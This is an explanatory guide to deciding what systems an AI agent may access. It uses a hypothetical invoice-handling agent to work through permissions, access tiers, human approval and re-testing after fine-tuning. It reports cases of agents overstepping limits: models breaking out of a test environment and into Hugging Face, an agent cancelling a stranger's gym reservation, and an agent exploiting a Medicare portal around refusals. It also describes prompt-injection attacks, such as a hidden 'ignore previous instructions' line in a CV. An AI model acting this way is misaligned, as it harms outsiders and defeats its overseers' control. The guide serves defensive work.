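# Granting AI agents access to systems: permissions, pre-deployment evaluation and re-testing

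## What an AI agent is and what granting it access involves

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it take actions. A language model on its own only produces text, because developers train it on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. When it is connected to a mailbox, a database or a payment system, it can also read messages, look up records and move money. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which systems it may access and what it may do there. Much of the evidence available for that decision comes from pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing the agent before it starts work. But the model can change afterwards, and a test of the earlier version may no longer justify the access.

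A hypothetical company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month by email. It sets up an agent that reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and prepares the payment. Some months later, the company fine-tunes the agent's model (trains it further) on past invoices so that it handles the suppliers' layouts better.

### How an agent acts

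The model inside this agent never touches the mailbox or the accounts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the sequence, which for one invoice would run like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The prompt holds the company's instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes.
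2. The model returns a tool call: a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, for instance "look up purchase order 4417".
3. The harness runs the lookup in the purchasing system.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model either requests another tool call, perhaps to prepare the payment, or writes a closing message, at which point the harness stops.

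In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

Control is possible at step 3 because a tool call is only a request, and ordinary code can refuse it or hold it for a person to review before anything happens. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers rather than through the customer's code, and several searches may finish before the customer's application receives a response.

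Access therefore goes to the whole assembly and not to the model. Suppose someone at the company adds a tool that sends email. The model is the same as yesterday, yet the agent can now pass supplier data to strangers. Testing has to follow the same boundary: in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together, so a score belongs to the pair. (Usage varies a little. Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from. For an access decision little hangs on this, since a change to either can change what the agent does.)

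Bolin explains that Codex confines its tool for running commands on the user's computer to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network connections. The sandbox doesn't cover Codex's other tools. Tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits. The servers that supply them can also change which tools they offer during a conversation, so what an agent can do could change after a company has approved it, even if no one has retrained the model.

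### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Much of the vocabulary for these decisions dates from 1975, when a pressing problem was how several people could share one large computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined the two basic operations. *Authentication* is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. For example, an accounts system checks that a request comes from the invoice agent. *Authorisation* is granting someone access to particular information. For example, an airline lets a booking clerk make and cancel reservations but not print the passenger list. A system can authenticate an agent correctly and still authorise it to do far more than it needs to.

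The remedy for excess rights is *least privilege*, the rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For example, an agent that only reads invoices from a mailbox gets no right to delete them. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that a right the agent needs for one action should lapse when the action is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule applies regardless of how reliable anyone thinks the program is, which is why it matters so much for agents.

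### The confused deputy

A program can hold exactly the rights its owners meant to give it and still do damage on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates written code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it the right to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had the right to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

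A *confused deputy* is a program whose authority someone uses to do what they are not authorised to do themselves. For example, a supplier who cannot order a payment might write to an agent that can. In Hardy's example, the fault arose because a compiler had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that had given it rights of its own. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy preferred to solve this with a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The customer would then have had to supply the right to write to the file along with its name.

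Hardy also observed that the code had been correct when it was written. It became wrong when the engineers added a permission, so testing the compiler before then would not have revealed the flaw. Likewise, an agent's test result holds for the permissions it had during the test.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can confuse a language model using only ordinary sentences. *Prompt injection* is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

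David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security engineers against likening prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by passing the input to the database in a way that ensures it is never treated as a command. No equivalent exists for a language model, which receives instructions and documents as one stream of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all of it. Training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions makes prompt injection harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from documents. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully fixed.

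The problem is harder because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has to take direction from a tool's documentation to use the tool at all. An invoice is an even plainer example, since it consists of instructions to pay a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date. The company cannot tell its agent to disregard every instruction that comes in by email, because the agent would then leave emailed invoices unpaid.

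The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with government cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how an agent that handles procurement might fail. In this hypothetical scenario, an organisation saves trouble by giving the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and alters contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because every action was authenticated under the agent's own trusted identity.

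### Why ordinary access control fits badly

Organisations already have ways of granting access to employees and software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise building on existing security frameworks, but warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. An employee's job changes slowly, and a supervisor can usually ask why a payment went out. An agent may act faster than anyone can watch, and may take different actions each time it is given the same prompt. If an agent hands part of a job to other agents, it can be hard to tell which component caused a bad result.

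Controls designed for software assume a fixed program. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a phone app. Its developer builds it for a definite purpose and chooses its permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to check that the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect, because the model works out the steps afresh for each request, and the permissions it needs also depend on the request. In another of their examples, a developer tells an agent working in a web browser to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where software teams track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Some mechanism would have to derive the new permissions from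 the new request, and by then the agent's working text includes whatever strangers have written on the page. Wiping that text first is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned.

Where to put a check depends on how the agent acts. If the invoice agent prepares payments through a tool that takes a payee and an amount, a rule about payees and amounts is easy to write. If it uses the accounting website with a mouse and keyboard, the harness receives clicks at screen positions, and no sensible rule about clicks will stop a fraudulent payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one solution for browser agents: checking the messages the browser sends to the website, where the action is recognisable again.

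The old principles still apply. Saltzer and Schroeder already required a system to check every access to every object, and distrusted designs that remember an earlier approval to save time. Reviewing an agent's permissions only on the first day breaks this rule, which is half a century old. Agents also make it harder to write the policy in advance. Zhang and colleagues propose having software learn it. In their framework, one component adjusts over time which data an agent may have for a task, while a separate firewall applies fixed rules to everything that enters or leaves. The split is sensible, but somebody also has to test the learned component.

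By this standard the invoice agent is a fairly easy case. It does the same job 2,000 times a month, and the company can list in advance most of the actions it needs. The hard part is telling a supplier's real change of bank details from a forged one, because the two may look the same on an invoice.

### Two grounds for granting access

The company might give its agent access to payments because it has evidence that the agent will behave well, such as test results or a clean record on last month's invoices. Or it may have set limits that hold even if the agent behaves badly, such as a payment system that rejects any payee not on an approved list. Most real decisions rely on both evidence and limits, which fail in different ways.

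Evidence of good behaviour is statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to take a forbidden action works only with a certain probability, which depends on what the model is reading. They give the example of a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. That error rate might be tolerable for honest mistakes. If the invoice agent mishandled 1% of its invoices at random, the company would have 20 to correct each month. But an attacker would look for wording that reliably causes the error and use it repeatedly.

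Limits work on the other side of the calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent does something harmful with a given invoice, and $L$ the largest loss that its permissions allow on that invoice. Then

$$\text{expected loss per invoice} \leq p \times L.$$

Tests estimate $p$. Permissions set $L$.

Fine-tuning shows why the difference matters. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by continuing the training on a smaller set of data, here the company's past invoices with their correct matches. The agent's name, tools and permissions stay the same, and so does $L$. But the tests measured $p$ for the old weights, and only evidence about the new weights can show how far $p$ has moved.

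A limit restricts what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs, only if it is enforced outside the model. A sentence in the prompt that forbids payments to new accounts works only as long as the model follows it, so it belongs with the evidence about behaviour. The same is true of training a model to rank its owner's instructions above other text, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as at best a probabilistic form of confinement. By contrast, the model's output cannot alter a rule in the payment system unless the agent also has the right to edit that rule.

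Limits alone are not enough either. An agent that could do no harm would be of little use in an accounts department, and somebody can try to exploit whatever freedom the company leaves it. For example, a fake invoice for a plausible sum from an approved supplier breaks no rule about payees. The company still has to rely on the agent's behaviour for the risk that remains within the limits.

Official advice is cautious about relying on such evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Matching invoices to purchase orders might qualify, but preparing payments is much less likely to. David C suggests judging the stakes without estimating the model's reliability, by assuming that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would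 be. If the organisation finds the risk that remains after adding safeguards unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. The company can work out the worst outcome only if it knows every system that the agent's tools can reach.

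## Listing what the agent can reach and sorting access into tiers

An inventory is a written list of everything an agent can read, change or contact. A job description can't replace it, because it may leave out some of the agent's access. For example, an agent that "handles supplier invoices" may have an email account that can also open the finance director's folders. The company can then sort the entries in the inventory into access tiers. An *access tier* is a named set of permissions, along with the evidence and human approval an agent needs to hold them.

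### Making the inventory

The list starts with the agent's identities, meaning every account it can act under. The invoice agent may have its own account in the purchasing system but reach the mailbox through the account of the clerk who set it up, which lets it read whatever the clerk can read. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026). The list also includes passwords stored in files the agent can open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any not in the registry.

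The company then lists the agent's tools, recording the version, supplier and accepted inputs of each. A tool that looks up a purchase order by number is easy to describe, but one that runs any command on a computer or fetches any web address allows a very large set of actions, and the company has to work out what those actions could reach.

The company lists which data the agent can read and which it can write, including the agent's own memory and logs. These permissions are often wider than intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. It also helps to note who else can write to each source. Only purchasing staff can write purchase orders, but anyone can email the invoices address, so a message there might contain a prompt injection.

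Network routes are easy to miss. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards turned off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to look for the solution to the test. A list of the test environment's internet connections might well have left out that internal software. A company should therefore list each internal program its agent can contact and everything that program can connect to.

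The last entries are other agents: any that read what this one writes, and any that exchange messages with it.

Each system's record of the rights attached to the agent's accounts is a better source for what the agent can reach than its builders' description of what they meant to connect. It is better still to log in to a test copy of the systems as the agent and try things it shouldn't be able to do, such as opening the payroll folder or paying a supplier who isn't on the approved list.

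All this takes time, and some practitioners doubt that it should come first. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio advises firms that already have agents running to skip the complete inventory. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt the firm most, writing down the three or four things that agent needs to do, and limiting it to those. This is sensible for a firm with dozens of agents already at work, but the invoice company has only one agent, which hasn't started yet, so a full list is feasible.

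### When a system accepts more than its rules allow

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, a free AI agent that anyone can install, to book his gym classes. The agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude, first booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym permitted. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the gym's website showed a limit that the underlying booking system did not enforce.

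Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the system let users cancel each other's reservations, a flaw that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also describes. It then cancelled the reservation of the person at the front of the queue. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent telling Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it said it couldn't.

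The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the case the day after ABC News reported it, and classed the incident as *specification gaming*, in which an AI system achieves the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. The system behind the website allowed more than the website itself did, so an inventory based on the website would have listed permission to cancel Andrew's bookings, when the agent could cancel anyone's.

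An agent at OpenAI went further in June while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

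The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the harm seems to have been limited. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the defence minister said the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use and no individual medical histories. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected that the agent had found a way around refusals. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

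Nobody had given either agent permission to do what it did. To find $L$, the largest loss in the bound $p \times L$, the company therefore has to check what each system will accept, which may be more than its owner intended. The company can test and repair its own payment system but not a supplier's website, so it should restrict which outside sites the agent may contact. The Medicare case also shows why "read-only" has to describe the agent's rights rather than its task, because that agent was assigned research and still wrote a file to a government server.

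A mistaken inventory can go unnoticed for a long time. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of runs. OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. It also reports that the Australian government has agreed to make AI companies disclose such incidents.

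### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent can be dangerous even if every line of its inventory looks reasonable, because permissions can be dangerous in combination. The combination to look for is access to private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Suppose the invoice agent can read the prices agreed with every supplier, reads invoices from the mailbox and can reply by email. A supplier could add small print to an invoice asking the agent to confirm the order by replying with rival suppliers' prices, and the agent might comply.

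Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this theft. Without the price list there is nothing to steal, without the invoice the supplier cannot instruct the agent, and without email the prices stay inside the company. An invoice agent has to read invoices and purchase orders, so the sensible permission to remove is the one that lets it send data out. Permissions that allow this can be hard to spot. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can send data out, because an attacker can get the agent to put the prices in the web address it requests.

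Other combinations cause damage without any data leaving. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the employee isn't on the team allowed to touch the logs.

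Permissions can also combine across agents. Say the company has a second agent that maintains supplier records. It can change bank details, and it reads notes that staff and other agents attach to each supplier. The invoice agent can't change bank details, but it can attach notes. A thief sends a forged invoice with a new account number for a supplier, and the invoice agent records the number in a note. The second agent reads the note and updates the supplier's bank details, so the next genuine payment goes to the thief.

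Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such chains before anyone exploits them. He models an organisation as a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), departments below it (depth 1) and individual systems and files further down. For two different resources, let $D$ be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between an action on one and an action on the other is

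$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $F$ is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. If two resources have only the company in common, $D = 0$ and $d$ lies between 0.5 and 1. If they share a department, $D = 1$ and $d$ lies between 0.125 and 0.25.

Parisel then draws a link from one agent to another under two conditions. The first agent must be able to write somewhere the second reads, or the two must be able to message each other. The greatest distance between their relevant actions must also reach a threshold the company chooses. For a link through shared files, the relevant actions are the first agent's writes and the second agent's reads. He counts everything a linked agent can do as part of the first agent's "effective autonomy", although this measures the first agent's reach more than its independence.

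Suppose the invoice agent writes payment drafts in the finance department and notes in the purchasing department, where the records agent reads them. The greatest distance is between departments, so it is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the link appears, and "change bank details" goes on the invoice agent's list.

But if both agents worked entirely within finance, the distance could not exceed 0.25, and the link would disappear at the same threshold even though the fraud would work just as well. The company could lower the threshold, but would then have more links to review. Parisel presents the score as a measure of risky configuration, does not claim that every link is a working attack, and demonstrates it on an illustrative company. A small firm can probably skip the score and ask, for each agent, who reads what it writes and what those readers can do.

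The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners repeat the common advice to divide work among several agents, and add that organisations should control what passes from one agent to the next. In this example, if the invoice agent could pass on only an invoice number and an amount, the forged account number would never reach the records agent.

### Ranking actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The company has to estimate likelihood from tests and operating records. It can mostly judge impact and reversibility in advance if it splits impact into the sensitivity of the information and the harm to people outside the company.

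| Action | Sensitivity of the information | Can the company undo it? | Who else could it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Moderate (agreed prices) | Nothing to undo while the contents stay inside | Suppliers, if their prices leak |
| Draft a payment | Moderate | Yes, by deleting the draft | Nobody |
| Send a payment | Moderate | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | The supplier, if the money goes elsewhere |
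| Change a supplier's bank details | High | The record, yes; payments already sent, perhaps not | The supplier, who may go unpaid |
| Delete log entries | High | Only from a backup | Anyone who later needs to find out what happened |

Each action should take the rank of its worst column, because an average can hide a serious problem. Cancelling a gym reservation harmed a stranger and the agent could not undo it, but the action might look mild on average because it involves almost no sensitive information.

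Harm to outsiders deserves its own column because outsiders never agreed to the risk, can't watch the agent and may have little recourse. For example, the Australian computer offences that might cover the gym case require proof that a person knew the access was unauthorised, as IBTimes UK points out, and Andrew had only asked about a place in a class.

### Access and autonomy as separate scales

How much an agent can reach is one question, and how closely a person supervises it is another. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They set out five levels, each named after the user's role:

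1. *Operator*: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator*: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. *Consultant*: the agent leads the work and asks the user for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. *Approver*: the agent works alone and turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
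5. *Observer*: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and research question each time. At the operator level, it suggests search terms while the user reads. At the observer level, it finds the literature, analyses data and delivers a finished report. They think the operator level suits high-stakes expert work and the approver level suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They doubt that the observer level is worth its risks in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

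Their example of the difference between access and autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, so it has little access and a lot of autonomy. The invoice company could similarly let an agent match invoices overnight unsupervised, provided it can only read. An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release has more access and less autonomy. If the company gave each agent a single risk score, it could easily lose track of which safeguard it was relying on. Someone might switch off the approval step while the clerk is on holiday, which would give the agent more autonomy without changing its list of permissions.

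An agent should not move up a tier just because a newer model scores better on tests of ability. Feng and colleagues note that a highly capable agent can still ask before each action, and a weak one can safely work alone on a simple task. The gym and Medicare cases illustrate a stronger reason: a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in the limits it meets. A less capable agent would probably have told Andrew that he was fourth in the queue and done nothing more. Greater capability should reduce honest mistakes, so it can lower $p$ for routine errors, but it can also raise the loss that is realistically within reach.

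Feng and colleagues don't quite keep capability out of their own scheme. To measure an agent's level, they propose first running it on tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers increase user involvement until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that could finish alone but reliably stops to ask would be rated level 5, even though the company would care most that it stops to ask. Their proposal that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level has the same problem.

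The guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, known as the Five Eyes guidance after the five countries' intelligence alliance, recommends a sequence of steps rather than numbered levels. Organisations should begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, increase access and autonomy in phases, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce either. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate added that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The two schemes work well together because a tier can specify both a set of permissions and a role for the user.

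### What human approval can and cannot catch

Requiring a person to approve an action works when that person can see what is about to happen and recognise that it is wrong. An approval step would very likely have prevented the gym cancellation. Andrew asked the agent to reverse it as soon as he found out, so he would presumably have refused a request to "cancel another member's reservation", though he might have accepted the same request if it had appeared as a line of code.

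A forged change of bank details is harder to catch, because the clerk sees the same convincing invoice as the agent. Approval helps only if the clerk checks something the agent didn't, for example by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. At the October conference, Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommended verifying sensitive requests by calling back on a known number.

Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues ask how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. The Five Eyes guidance avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the system's designers or operators. For example, if the harness holds every call to the payment tool until a clerk responds, the check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

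The usual objection is that people stop paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with its user's) gradually persuading a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They raise both as open questions and give no measurements. The concern is still plausible, because a clerk with 2,000 invoices a month would review about 95 each working day, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. If one forgery arrives every three months, the clerk will review about 6,000 invoices between forgeries.

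The company can measure this for itself by planting bad drafts and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk catches a fraction $c$ of the harmful drafts, then

$$\text{expected loss per invoice} \leq p \times (1-c) \times L.$$

The bound falls to a tenth if the clerk catches 90%, but doesn't change if the clerk approves everything. Since $c$ probably falls as the clerk gets more drafts to review, asking for approval less often could make each approval more useful.

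At the same conference, held in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about how much human review is feasible. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas questioned whether agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back. MeriTalk reports these as opinions, and neither man seems to have offered data.

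They may also have been answering slightly different questions, since a person can oversee an agent without approving each step. In practice, whether a person should approve an action first depends on whether it can be undone. A report the next morning is soon enough if the agent has filed an invoice in the wrong folder, but too late if it has sent money to a thief. The Five Eyes guidance takes roughly this position and reserves human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. For moderate stakes, it suggests approval by several agents. That deserves less confidence than a second person's review, because agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

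### How much access agents have in practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations give agents access before defining its limits. 1Password, which sells password and credential management software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents accessed data they weren't approved to access, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that stayed active after the task ended. Nearly half (47%) had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions embedded in a web page, document, email or tool output.

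In the other survey, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Help Net Security names no sponsor for the survey, though the only expert it quotes is Nandakumara of Illumio. 62% of respondents agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do, making it the least-chosen option.

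The surveys are good evidence that over-broad access is common, but poor evidence of exactly how common. 1Password is building a product that ties each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it, so it benefits from alarming results. The respondents also may not know the answers. In the larger survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An organisation that can't trace its agents' actions can only guess how much data they touched, and may guess too low.

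Nandakumara explains that defining a new agent's permissions is hard and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, so organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". It is easier to start with very little access and have each grant expire unless somebody renews it.

### Tiers for the invoice agent

The table below shows how the company might arrange this if it starts on 1 January 2027 and the agent moves up on schedule. The pass marks and dates are illustrative.

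| Tier | What the agent may do | Clerk's role | Evidence required first | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Synthetic data | Process made-up invoices in a sealed copy of the systems | Observer | A complete inventory; a check that the copy has no route to live systems | 31 January 2027 |
| 1. Read-only | Read real invoices and purchase orders and display its matches; no right to write or send | Observer | 98% correct on 500 made-up invoices; no forbidden tool calls on 100 more with planted instructions; a check for outward channels | 31 March 2027 |
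| 2. Drafts | Prepare payments, which a person releases | Approver | Two months of matches compared with the clerks' own, at most 1% wrong; a test on forged invoices | 30 June 2027 |
| 3. Small payments | Pay under €500 to known suppliers, once per invoice; larger payments stay at tier 2 | Observer below €500, approver above | Three months of drafts with the clerks' corrections; the clerks' catch rate on planted errors; proof that the payment system rejects payments outside the limits | 31 July 2027 |
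| Never | Change bank details, directly or through another agent | A person makes the change after phoning the supplier | No evidence is enough | No expiry |

The clerk doesn't need to supervise the agent at tiers 0 and 1, because the agent can't change anything that matters. Supervision becomes tighter at tier 2, when the agent starts to prepare payments, and loosens at tier 3 only for small amounts. How far the company can rely on the test scores is a separate question, but it can check the payment limits directly by trying to pay €500, pay an unlisted supplier and pay one invoice twice, and seeing whether the system blocks each attempt.

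Tier 3 still leaves a considerable risk. The rule of one payment per invoice prevents the agent from paying a large bill in small pieces, but somebody could send many small invoices. If each of the 2,000 invoices in a month came to just under €500, the agent could pay out almost €1 million without breaking a rule. A monthly limit on total payments would reduce that amount. An outsider would gain little because the money goes to the accounts on file for known suppliers, but a dishonest supplier could still profit.

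The tier therefore depends on nobody tampering with those accounts, so the agent may not change bank details, however well it does in testing. Suppliers seldom change banks, so automating the job would save little work, and a single forged change could divert every later payment meant for that supplier. The company also has to remove the right to edit bank details from the agent that maintains supplier records, because that right would give the first agent an indirect way to change them.

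The expiry dates stop a forgotten grant from lasting indefinitely, but they don't account for changes made before the grant expires. If the company fine-tunes the model on 10 July, the permission to make small payments remains valid for another three weeks, even though the evidence supporting it is about the old version.

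## Limiting each task to the permissions it needs

An access tier covers everything the invoice agent may do in a month, but a single task needs far less. At tier 3, the agent can pay any known supplier up to €500. To handle one €320 invoice, it only needs permission to pay that supplier €320 once. If it keeps its other permissions during the task, whoever wrote the invoice could include instructions that lead the agent to misuse them.

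### Five places to narrow permissions

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide what an agent may do at each tool call, rather than trust it broadly from the start. They distinguish five things a system can narrow. For the invoice agent, these would be:

1. *The tools the model sees.* The harness leaves the payment tool off the list while the agent is still matching the invoice.
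2. *Whether the task needs the call now.* The payment system refuses to pay until the warehouse has recorded the delivery.
3. *The arguments of the call.* The payment tool accepts this supplier and this amount, and no others.
4. *The data that comes back.* Looking up order 4417 returns the total and the delivery date, but not the discount the supplier agreed.
5. *What a sub-agent receives.* If the agent asks a second agent to read an attachment, that agent gets the attachment and no payment tool.

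Agent software often lets a builder choose an agent's tools but doesn't check whether each tool call is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found this to be the default in the frameworks it audited. Hiding a tool from the model also doesn't block access if the harness will still run the tool when the model calls it by name.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for programming agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it proposes what the sub-agent may do, and the harness derives the sub-agent's permissions from the ceiling. Text hidden in a file might persuade the main agent to request more permissions than the sub-agent needs, but it cannot raise the ceiling, because the harness set it before the agent read the file.

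### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

A company could skip most of this work if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three with wider powers, any of which could finish the job. In one task, an agent asked to enrol a student in a biology course can use the adviser's enrolment tool or an administrator's tool that ignores the course rules. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as an unavailable server, but a second call works. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns before trying all three ordinary ones.

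Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest failure rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool errors made failures more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and found that this measure misses many cases. An agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one passes the original test, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 failed the original test in 18.0% of tasks but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. However, few real systems return an error on every first request.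 When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks.

They also tried two remedies. The first instructed the models to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. The second labelled each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool at any point.

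| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
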